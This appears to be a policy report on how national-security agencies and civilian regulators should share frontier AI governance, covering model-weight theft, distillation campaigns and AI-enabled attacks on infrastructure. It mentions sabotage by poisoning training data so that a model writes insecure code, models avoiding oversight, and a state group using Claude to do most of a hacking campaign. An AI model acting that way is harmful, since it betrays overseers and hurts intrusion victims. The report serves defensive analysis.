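# National-Security Agencies and Civilian Regulators in the Governance of Frontier AI

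## The work to be divided and the bodies that could do it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model that programs well can write useful software, but it can also search other people's software for flaws and work out how to break in through them. This hacking ability became a much higher priority for the US government in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent convened the heads of the largest banks the same day, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government*, a guide from Horizon, which places technologists in federal offices. Six months earlier, the Treasury had done very little on AI.

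When a company trains a model that can break into computer networks, which public body should deal with the company, and for what purpose? A government might want to warn the company about spies, test the model in secret, tell the company which safeguards to keep, or fine it for failing to keep them. These jobs require different knowledge and legal powers, and one office need not do them all.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, without paying to train it and without the company's safeguards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the Chinese Communist Party could rapidly adapt stolen American weights to its own ends. It also thinks that a defence against state-level attackers could take years to develop, because the company has to protect the model while huge numbers of untrusted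 users are using it.

Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking, by what methods and against which targets. It can be as simple as the address of a server where a foreign intelligence service collects stolen files. A company that knows the address can block it and search its records for past connections to it. Companies learn some of this by monitoring their own networks. An agency that already monitors the foreign service may learn it before the attack begins.

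### Eight jobs

The work in dispute comes down to eight functions.

- Threat intelligence. When the National Security Agency (NSA) launched an AI Security Center in 2023, its director promised that the centre would help industry understand threats to its intellectual property, as MeriTalk reported in *NSA Launching New AI Security Center*. Information can flow the other way too, since AI companies see attacks on their own systems that agencies may miss.
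- Help during an intrusion. Suppose a company discovers at midnight that an engineer's account is copying weights to an unknown server. It needs people who can find the way in, close it, and check whether the intruder has left another.
- Classified testing. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has worked with the national laboratories to test Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment. The testers look for help with nuclear and radiological proliferation, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.
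- Standard-setting. Somebody has to write down what good practice is. CSET would like the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, to publish guidance on the level of risk at which a company should hold a model back, because a company that expects its rivals to release a similar model is under pressure to go ahead anyway.
- Audit. An audit is a check of a company's practices and records against a stated standard, by someone independent of the company. Signatories of a White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.
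- Incident reporting. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a standard form on which companies and outside researchers would report, among other things, the theft of a model or signs that a model is avoiding oversight.
- Licensing. The think tank Third Way, in *Check Before Launch*, proposes a mandatory review of the most powerful models. A company whose model failed could not release it to the public.
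- Enforcement. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force to organise its criminal and civil cases involving AI. The law firm Bracewell describes its remit in *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

In practice, the functions on this list overlap. A company that asks for help may have to admit that it ignored its own security policy, which makes its request an incident report as well, and possibly evidence for a fine. Testing can also turn into licensing, and the Asia Society observes that some people already see voluntary pre-release review as the start of a licensing regime. Anyone who proposes giving these functions to different bodies has to say what happens to information that passes from one function to another.

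### What makes a function regulatory

Britain's *Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006* defines a "regulatory function" but not a regulator. A regulatory function is a function under legislation of imposing requirements, setting standards or giving guidance about an activity, or of securing compliance with them. According to the government's explanatory notes, the Act doesn't define a regulator because departments, local councils and independent authorities can all hold such functions, and one body may make a rule that a different body enforces. So we cannot tell whether a particular piece of the NSA's work is regulation just from knowing that the NSA is a security agency.

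The British definition is very wide, though, and can cover official advice if a statute provides for it. The dispute over frontier AI is mostly about compulsion, so a narrower test is more useful. Much of its vocabulary comes from the American *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text. A "rule" is an agency statement, with future effect, that puts law or policy into practice. An "order" is an agency's final disposition of a matter other than rule-making, including decisions on licences. A "sanction" can be a fine, a seizure, the loss of a licence or any other compulsory or restrictive action. We can combine these terms with the familiar requirement that the company be able to respond. A function is then regulatory in the full sense when it has five parts: a published standard, a duty on the company to meet it, a finding about whether the company has done so, a sanction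 if it has not, and a right to contest the result.

In an invented example, a rule requires every frontier developer to log each access to its model weights. An inspector reads three months of logs, finds nine days missing and proposes a fine. The company appeals to a tribunal, arguing that a faulty clock misdated the entries. The example contains all five parts, and none requires secret intelligence.

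The warning about a foreign server has none of the five parts, because the agency applies no standard to the company, makes no finding against it and threatens nothing. Most of the arrangements that governments have made or considered for frontier AI fall between these two examples. The White House accord contains commitments, and its auditors may well make findings, but the companies signed voluntarily and hire the auditors themselves. The classified hacking test under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), produces a finding about a model but doesn't oblige any company to submit one.

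The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework for testing models before release. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model, and developers would have to take part, but CAISI could not block a release even if the model did badly. A developer could also go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute is therefore concerned that the requirement has force only if CAISI has the staff and tools to finish on time.

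Enforcement also needs to be divided into regulation and ordinary criminal justice. Fining a developer for missing logs is regulation, while prosecuting a criminal who used the developer's model to rob a bank is criminal justice. The 2006 Act excludes the conduct of court proceedings from its definition of regulation. The Justice Department's task force covers misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudulent companies, so much of its work will be ordinary criminal justice. Its lawyers' ability to bring cases about AI does not alone make it a regulator of AI companies.

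American agencies must normally give public notice of a proposed rule, but the *Administrative Procedure Act* exempts rule-making to the extent that it involves a military or foreign affairs function. The exemption depends on the function, so giving a rule to a defence agency would not automatically trigger it, but would make the exemption easier to claim.

### Three kinds of body

Sorting public bodies by their powers gives three kinds.

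A security agency's main task is intelligence, defence or protection against hostile actors. It holds secret information and can often act on it quickly. It does not routinely write rules for private companies or punish those that break them, though it may have firm authority inside government. The director of the NSA, for example, is also responsible for the security of classified and military networks.

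A technical evaluator tests models and reports what it finds, but it cannot demand a model or stop its release. Companies still cooperate quite closely. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes developers handing over versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

A civilian regulator sits outside defence and intelligence. It can set or apply binding rules, inspect companies and penalise them, and the companies can appeal. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) contrasts the treatment of AI with the work of the American car-safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. A regulator can therefore do its own testing, as a technical evaluator does, but the evaluator has no power to set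 binding rules.

The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in Washington, where officials who know how to test a frontier model tend to lack the power to act on the result, while agencies with strong security powers were not built to test models. That description seems right, but it leaves open how to close the gap. A government could give the evaluator legal powers, teach the security agency to test models, or require the security agency to act on the evaluator's findings.

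### The agencies

The NSA, part of the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), collects signals intelligence from foreign communications and is also a cybersecurity agency. It renamed its AI centre the Super Intelligence Security Center after the administration decided to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leads the defence of civilian federal networks and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, finance and health care whose failure would seriously harm the public. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads investigations of computer intrusions.

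The Director of National Intelligence oversees the US intelligence agencies. In October 2026 President Trump also put the current director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The force has 120 days to make recommendations on subjects including how AI companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. An intelligence chief is therefore leading a review of incident reporting, which regulators handle in many industries.

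The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, which have supercomputers and nuclear, chemical and biological expertise. CAISI is the AI testing centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The government called it the AI Safety Institute until 2025 and renamed it CAISSI in autumn 2026, but this report uses the most familiar name, CAISI, for all periods. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and competition law and can act against a company that misleads customers about a product's safety.

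Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations on cyber threats and helps them respond to serious attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but has no direct regulatory powers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can investigate and fine online services, but its remit covers the service and not the frontier model behind it. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission can fine developers, demand documents from them and evaluate their models.

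Ofcom and the FTC are clearly civilian regulators, and the NSA is clearly a security agency. Several of the others are hybrids. CISA has a security mission but belongs to a civilian department, the Department of Homeland Security, and its binding directives apply to federal agencies, not AI companies. Its British counterpart, the NCSC, does much the same job but is a division of GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency, as ITPro notes in *What is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency*. The FBI is both a police force and a member of the intelligence community. The Energy Department is a civilian department with nuclear weapons laboratories. The EU AI Office is a different kind of hybrid, a regulator that can also do technical evaluation.

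The technical evaluators have moved closer to the security agencies. CAISI's June 2025 mandate put it in charge of unclassified evaluations, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. By May 2026 its agreements with developers also supported testing in classified environments. The British institute works with the NCSC, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became its interim director, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI's place in government is also unsettled. In October 2026 the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

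The Bureau of Industry and Security, a Commerce Department office that few people think of as an AI regulator, is perhaps the most instructive hybrid. It administers export controls, which are binding rules with a national-security purpose. In June 2026 Commerce used them to restrict foreign access to one model, Anthropic's Fable 5. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes the department as asserting expansive authority over access to AI models. The restriction was the closest thing to licensing that the federal government had yet applied to a frontier model, and it came from a civilian department acting under a security law. Yet *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* finds that neither the bureau nor CAISI has a mandate to make companies report AI incidents.

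Congress may fill some of these gaps. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised bill that would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. The bill was still a draft at the start of December.

### Three views and four questions

Within the US government, the dispute has centred on testing. Some officials want it to run through the NSA, CNN reported, while others reply that only CAISI has the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would get in the way. But testing is only one of eight functions, and there are three views in the wider debate about who should perform them. The first is that security agencies should be in charge, because the gravest dangers come from hostile states and the relevant knowledge is secret. The second is that a civilian regulator should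 lead, because private companies should answer to public rules that they can challenge. The third is that the work should be divided by function, with security agencies handling intelligence and emergency help and a regulator handling audit and penalties.

People who hold these views often agree about the danger and still part company on four questions:

- Will companies be open with a body that can punish them?
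- Can an agency judge a technology fairly when it wants to use that technology itself?
- Can a company contest a decision that rests on a secret test?
- Which bodies have the staff, the skills and the access to do the work?

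## Protecting AI companies from foreign intrusion

People on all sides of this debate tend to agree that security agencies should help protect AI companies from foreign spies. A civilian regulator can order a company to guard its model weights, but it has no way of learning that a foreign intelligence service chose that company as a target last week. People disagree about how much the agencies can add to what companies already know, and how much access companies should give them.

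### What there is to steal

Model weights are the obvious target because running a model costs far less than training it. In a study on securing weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) put the cost of running a frontier model at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

A foreign service might prefer to steal the training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND study, reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer who stole two years' worth of methods, and had none of them already, could do the same work with an eighth of the computing power. That would matter a great deal to a country short of chips.

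Training methods are also easier to take from a company than model weights are. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing the transfer, but an engineer can explain a training method in conversation.

*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that companies usually use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. A spy inside the company could learn what an unreleased model can do, or use it.

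An intruder might sabotage a model instead of stealing its weights, for example by altering training data so that the model writes insecure code in certain circumstances. According to Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center*, the NSA set up its AI centre after an internal study had identified both theft and sabotage of models as a major national security challenge. RAND's work on weights deals only with theft, so a company that followed all of its advice could still need further protection against sabotage.

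### Four ways in

RAND lists 38 methods of attack that could help someone steal weights. Most belong to one of four routes.

The first is network intrusion, which often starts with an ordinary weakness. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a password manager company. Its attackers began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which the software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier.

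The second route is through insiders. A foreign service can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. The people Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human routes as highly feasible, even for weak attackers. Researchers also give away sensitive information unintentionally in conference talks and casual conversation.

Even an AI company that guards its own offices well may be exposed through its contractors, cloud providers and imported hardware. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting internal models, describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached the Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began the model's limited release. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but if ordinary outsiders could gain that access, a foreign intelligence service presumably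 could too.

The fourth route is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. This can copy much of the other model's ability without a break-in or access to its weights. The attacker, who looks like a customer to the company, opens accounts, asks millions of questions and keeps the answers.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study, including six government specialists in information security and 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. It used their judgments to define five security levels, each matched to a more capable attacker than the last. People in the field still use these levels as a common vocabulary.

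| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Insider-threat programme, joint approval for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
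| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much the attacker is assumed to want the weights. SL4 should stop operations that a leading state can run more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 should stop those that the state reserves for a handful of targets and can staff with a dedicated team for each one.

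RAND concluded that no company could reach SL5 in 2024. Ready-made products and normal industry practice could not protect a system connected to the internet against a determined and capable state, and some of the necessary equipment did not exist. Reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community.

Many of the national security experts consulted for a RAND study said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew about had never become public. A company that plans its defences from published cases is therefore preparing only for attacks that were detected and disclosed. National-security agencies have seen more of the attacks that never became public.

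This finding deserves some caution because it summarises expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the highest security levels. Some thought that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the second group is right, government help might only delay such an operation.

### How well protected the companies are

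Nothing published since 2024 suggests that a frontier company has reached SL5. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights hosted by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at about SL3. Rosen and Covino think most of them are vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals.

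These estimates come from outsiders, and the FAR.AI speaker warned that nobody states the real levels publicly. Companies have good reason not to publish their weaknesses. Still, all three estimates fall short of what RAND thought necessary against a state that makes one company a priority.

Work on the highest security level, SL5, has started. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026, sets out a first version of a standard for data centres, though building one that meets it will take further work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a related effort with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, national security officials and chip suppliers.

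Training methods may be harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up knowledge so that few people understand a valuable method in full. The top two of their own five levels require isolated rooms, limits on researchers' travel and communication, and vetting to government standards. They think some of these measures might be impossible without government involvement. A company cannot easily find out on its own whether a job applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service.

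### From a lead to an indictment

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a foreign intelligence officer tells a colleague that he can log in to an American AI company's network with an engineer's account. The company could not lawfully have obtained this lead itself, because it may monitor its own network but not break into anyone else's. A civilian regulator has no power to intercept foreign communications either, and giving it that power would make it an intelligence agency.

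The NSA must then lower the message's classification. The message is secret mainly because it reveals that the NSA can read this officer's mail, and he will change his habits if he finds out. So the agency leaves out the source and writes a shorter warning to reset this account and search for connections to this address. Only people who know the source can judge how much they can safely reveal, so nobody outside the intelligence agencies can take over this step. The company therefore receives an instruction without the evidence behind it, and may have to take an expensive system offline on trust.

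Next, somebody has to notify the victim. In the United States this is often the FBI, which has offices around the country. A regulator could also do it, since giving a warning requires no secret powers. Whoever gives the warning has to choose the recipient carefully, because the intruder may be reading the company's email, and an insider may work on the security team.

The company and the agency can now search the network together. The company has the logs and knows what normal activity looks like, while the agency may know which tools this group uses and where it tends to hide a second way in. Private security firms do much of this work, and agencies can also request it without entering anyone's network. After one advisory on hackers linked to China, for example, CISA and its partners urged all organisations to hunt for signs of compromise. A regulator could hire equally skilled investigators,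 but they would lack the agency's classified information, and their search would also serve as an inspection.

Reports from victims also help the agencies, because reports that may look trivial on their own can together reveal a campaign. The American Hospital Association's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) contains an August 2026 warning about QTFY, a hacking group linked to China. The warning invites organisations to give the FBI the time and place of an incident, the type of activity and the equipment involved.

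Attribution means identifying who carried out an intrusion. Companies can make considerable progress by comparing the servers, code and working hours involved with those in earlier attacks, although a careful attacker can fake such clues. An intelligence agency may be able to check a company's conclusion by listening to the suspects discuss the operation. A government can also impose consequences when it publicly accuses another government.

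The last step is to impose consequences on the intruders. A company can close accounts, block addresses and sue, but it cannot lawfully disable a server in another country, as the US military's Cyber Command can. The FBI can seize servers in the United States with a court's permission, the Treasury can freeze assets, and the Justice Department can bring charges. The last two are civilian departments, so the intelligence agencies do not fully control even this process. Prosecutors also need evidence they can show in court, which can mean another argument about declassification, and hackers who work for a foreign state rarely appear for trial.

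### What the agencies offer now

The NSA placed its AI centre, now the Super Intelligence Security Center, inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the office through which it works with industry. On its web page *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the agency promises to defend the nation's AI by using intelligence in partnership with companies. But it defines the centre's purpose more narrowly, as promoting secure AI within national security systems and the defence industrial base (the companies that supply the military). An AI company that sells mostly to the public is a borderline case under that definition.

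President Trump moved the boundary in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure the country's most advanced AI, including against malicious distillation. The NSA's director is to work through the AI centre. The partnerships may include:

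- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which testers play the attacker
- help with vetting personnel
- security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence suppliers.

The list corresponds quite closely to the gaps RAND identified, particularly on vetting and research. However, the agencies "may" help "willing" companies, so either side can decline. The President also stated that the memorandum creates no enforceable rights, so a company that asks for help and gets none has no legal claim.

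In a less noticed clause that could prove just as important, the President told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI that threatens American interests. If few analysts are watching foreign AI developers, there will be few leads to declassify for warnings to companies, however good the partnership.

Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the President also uses the memorandum to press the same agencies to adopt frontier models faster. The NSA therefore protects these companies and is also a prospective customer.

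### When the company knows first

In the hypothetical case of the intercepted message, the agency knew something that the company did not. With distillation, the company is often the one with the information, because the evidence is in its own account records.

The companies were the first to disclose distillation attacks publicly. According to Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each announced in February 2026 that they had suffered such attacks. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so the pattern shows up only when someone looks at thousands of accounts together.

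In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent agency heads a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare doubted that the government's plan would frighten any Chinese laboratory.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a detailed official warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

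According to the agencies, these companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. They also send requests through grey-market intermediaries, known as transfer stations, which hide the country of origin. When an American company blocks one route, automated systems switch to another.

The agencies recommended looking for abnormal patterns of use, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing intelligence between model companies, cloud providers and intermediaries. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists round-the-clock account activity as one warning sign and notes that a company can also move a suspect to a weaker model without telling them. This seems risky, since a company that guesses wrong will secretly be giving an honest customer worse answers.

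An American company can see the questions sent to its model and the answers, but it can't normally see what happens to them afterwards. The agencies claimed to know some of this, for example that Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. They may have learned it from intelligence, from the companies or from public research. By putting the cases together, the agencies also told each company about campaigns against its competitors.

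Some details in the agencies' account are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Yet they date R1's release to early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The data may have gone into later versions of DeepSeek's models, but readers cannot check this without the underlying evidence. Public attributions based on secret sources generally have this problem.

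Companies can pool some of this knowledge without the government. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its director told a House subcommittee that all six have signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). If one member identifies a network of fraudulent accounts, the others can check for it.

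One gap is that the Forum's six members do not include xAI, although the agencies named its Grok models among the targets. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to the government. He represents the industry and can be expected to favour voluntary channels, but his concern about antitrust law is plausible, because a company lawyer who is unsure of the law will probably advise saying less. Whether volunteered information should be protected from regulators is a larger dispute.

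The clearest case of a company passing intelligence to the state involved an attack carried out with an AI model. In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on a group it called GTG-1002. It judged with high confidence that the group was working for the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with human operators making decisions at perhaps four to six points in each campaign.

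Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. A private company therefore produced the lead, warned victims and attributed the operation, work we might have expected a security agency to do. It could do this because the attackers were typing their instructions into its product, but it could not pursue them outside that product. Once they lost their accounts, they could move to another company's model or run their own, and only a government could go after their servers or employers.

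### Clearances, delay and trust

A security clearance is official permission to see classified information, and it normally requires a background investigation. Many AI company employees don't have a clearance, including foreign citizens who would struggle to get one. A head of security who has one might learn about a threat but not be allowed to explain it to the engineer who has to fix it.

Declassification also takes time. The September warning came about seven months after the companies' own announcements and nearly two years after the campaigns it describes began. The agencies may well have warned the companies privately long before, so the public dates do not show how long the targets waited. Judging by those dates, though, a smaller company with no private channel to the government might have waited a long time.

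Companies have reasons to keep an intelligence agency at a distance. Their systems hold private conversations with customers all over the world, and foreign customers may object to the NSA's involvement, even if it is there to protect the company. A company that gives an agency a detailed description of its defences also gives foreign intelligence services a second place to look for it. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

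Political disputes could also interrupt the cooperation. In the June memorandum, the President told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policies on military and intelligence use of AI. Agencies may grant exceptions for threat-intelligence sharing, but for no more than a year at a time.

Before the memorandum, Rosen and Covino proposed that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and their data centres, with voluntary threat detection. The NSA already offers defence suppliers a service that blocks connections to internet addresses it knows to be malicious. An AI company could use a similar service without letting NSA staff into its network, although the NSA would still learn something about the connections the company's computers try to make.

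To address secrecy, they want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build channels for sending industry timely warnings at suitable classification levels. The same office would combine classified intelligence with the reports that CAISI receives from companies. They also propose a reserve of outside experts with existing clearances whom the government could call on in a crisis. This would bring in more people with both kinds of knowledge, though it would not give clearances to the company's own engineers.

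Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than build new institutions, because people share information more readily with those they already trust. The two approaches are compatible if the intelligence office sends its warnings through CAISI and the Forum, but they conflict if companies must report the same incident to another body.

Voluntary threat detection seems the easiest of these proposals to start with, since it builds on a service the NSA already runs and requires companies to give up relatively little. It would help mainly against network intrusion. A filter on internet addresses will not detect an employee describing a training method to a friend, or someone distilling a model through 24,000 apparently ordinary accounts.

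## Protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attack

A hacker who uses an AI model to find flaws in common software can harm every organisation that runs it, and most of those organisations have never dealt with an AI company. Suppose a model can find a flaw in a program that controls the pumps at 2,000 water utilities. The AI developer knows that its model can find such flaws. The software's maker can write a fix but may not know who still runs old versions. Each utility knows where it runs the program and when it can restart its pumps, and an intelligence agency may know that a foreign group is already using the flaw. Someone has to combine this information before the attackers reach the utilities.

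The order in which people learn of a flaw matters a lot. If the developer announces it at once, attackers hear of it before a patch exists. Releasing a patch also reveals the flaw, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. But in a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 45 per cent of IT service providers had taken more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, Help Net Security reported.

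### Giving defenders the model first

A developer can give defenders time to prepare by letting them use a model before anyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and reports that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software were given access. The company also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. One of the flaws Mythos found was a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

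Finding flaws proved easier than fixing them. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. It had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or about 14 per cent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

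The 14 per cent figure probably makes the problem look worse than it was. By convention, maintainers get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Anthropic also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers had released without announcing them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a model that finds many flaws, but independent security firms did most of the checking. Of 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos had rated serious, about 91 per cent proved to be real flaws and 62 per cent proved serious.

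In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Giving priority to such organisations is a sensible way to ration access, but it favours large organisations and software makers. A rural hospital rarely writes its own software. It benefits indirectly when the maker of its records system fixes a flaw, but it mostly needs someone to install the patch without disrupting patient care.

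Under this arrangement, a private company also decides which hospitals and utilities become safer first. Anthropic seems to recognise this difficulty, since it suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually be the right one to run the work. In October it moved the project's members into a wider programme with three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

### Patching in order of danger

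An operator that faces hundreds of patches needs to know which ones can't wait. CISA gave federal agencies a method on 10 June, in a directive called BOD 26-04. An agency has to ask four questions about a flaw:

- Can outsiders reach the affected machine over the internet?
- Have attackers already used the flaw?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- Would a successful attack give full control of the system?

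If at least three of the answers are yes, the agency has three days to install the patch. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports that CISA found only 1 per cent of agencies' flaws fell into this group, while more than 60 per cent could wait for the next system update. In some cases an agency must also check whether someone broke in before the patch arrived (CISA 2026).

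The 1 per cent figure may not hold, because attackers will be able to exploit more flaws automatically as AI tools improve. Those flaws will then pass the third question and move into the three-day group. Operators that can't patch in time can use stopgaps. For example, OpenAI and Cisco have released a free tool that blocks the behaviour an attack depends on while a Linux machine keeps running, which could suit a hospital that can't restart a server in the middle of the day.

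CISA can act faster still by issuing an emergency directive. In December 2020, after Russian spies had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected products immediately. But such orders don't bind private companies, so CISA can only urge a power company to follow the same timetable. The Energy Secretary, however, can order emergency measures for the electricity grid once the President has declared a grid security emergency.

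### Warnings to operators

Most private operators therefore get advice, which reaches them through intermediaries. The day after CISA issued its patching directive, WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, explained it to water utilities in *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape* (2026). A small utility is more likely to read WaterISAC's bulletins than an order addressed to federal agencies.

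Public warnings can lag well behind attackers. On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source tool that directs AI models through the stages of a break-in. Hackers had been using it since at least August, and in some cases they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). A public advisory can't stop a break-in that fast, but it can persuade other operators to close the same openings. A three-month delay leaves those operators exposed for longer, but the advisory is still useful when it arrives.

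CISA followed on 30 November with an alert about a family of such tools, after responding to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. It didn't say how many. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA thought the tools let attackers work faster and against more targets, but with the same techniques and against the same weaknesses as before. If so, ordinary precautions such as stronger logins and separated networks still work, and utilities can benefit from them without using a frontier model.

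In some cases, though, AI agents have found new flaws during attacks. Amazon's security researchers described agents that spent nearly a day failing to break into university servers, then discovered a flaw in medical-imaging software that was previously unknown, so no patching timetable could have protected the first victim. Help Net Security reported that the operator had supplied little more than a list of addresses and a goal. *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that CISA has issued a warning about the flaw.

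### The executive order and Gold Eagle

President Trump addressed the coordination problem in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register text contains three main provisions on infrastructure and a separate section on testing models.

The President gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse would keep different teams from scanning the same software, confirm that reported flaws are real, and help decide which patches should go out first. AI companies and infrastructure operators would take part voluntarily.

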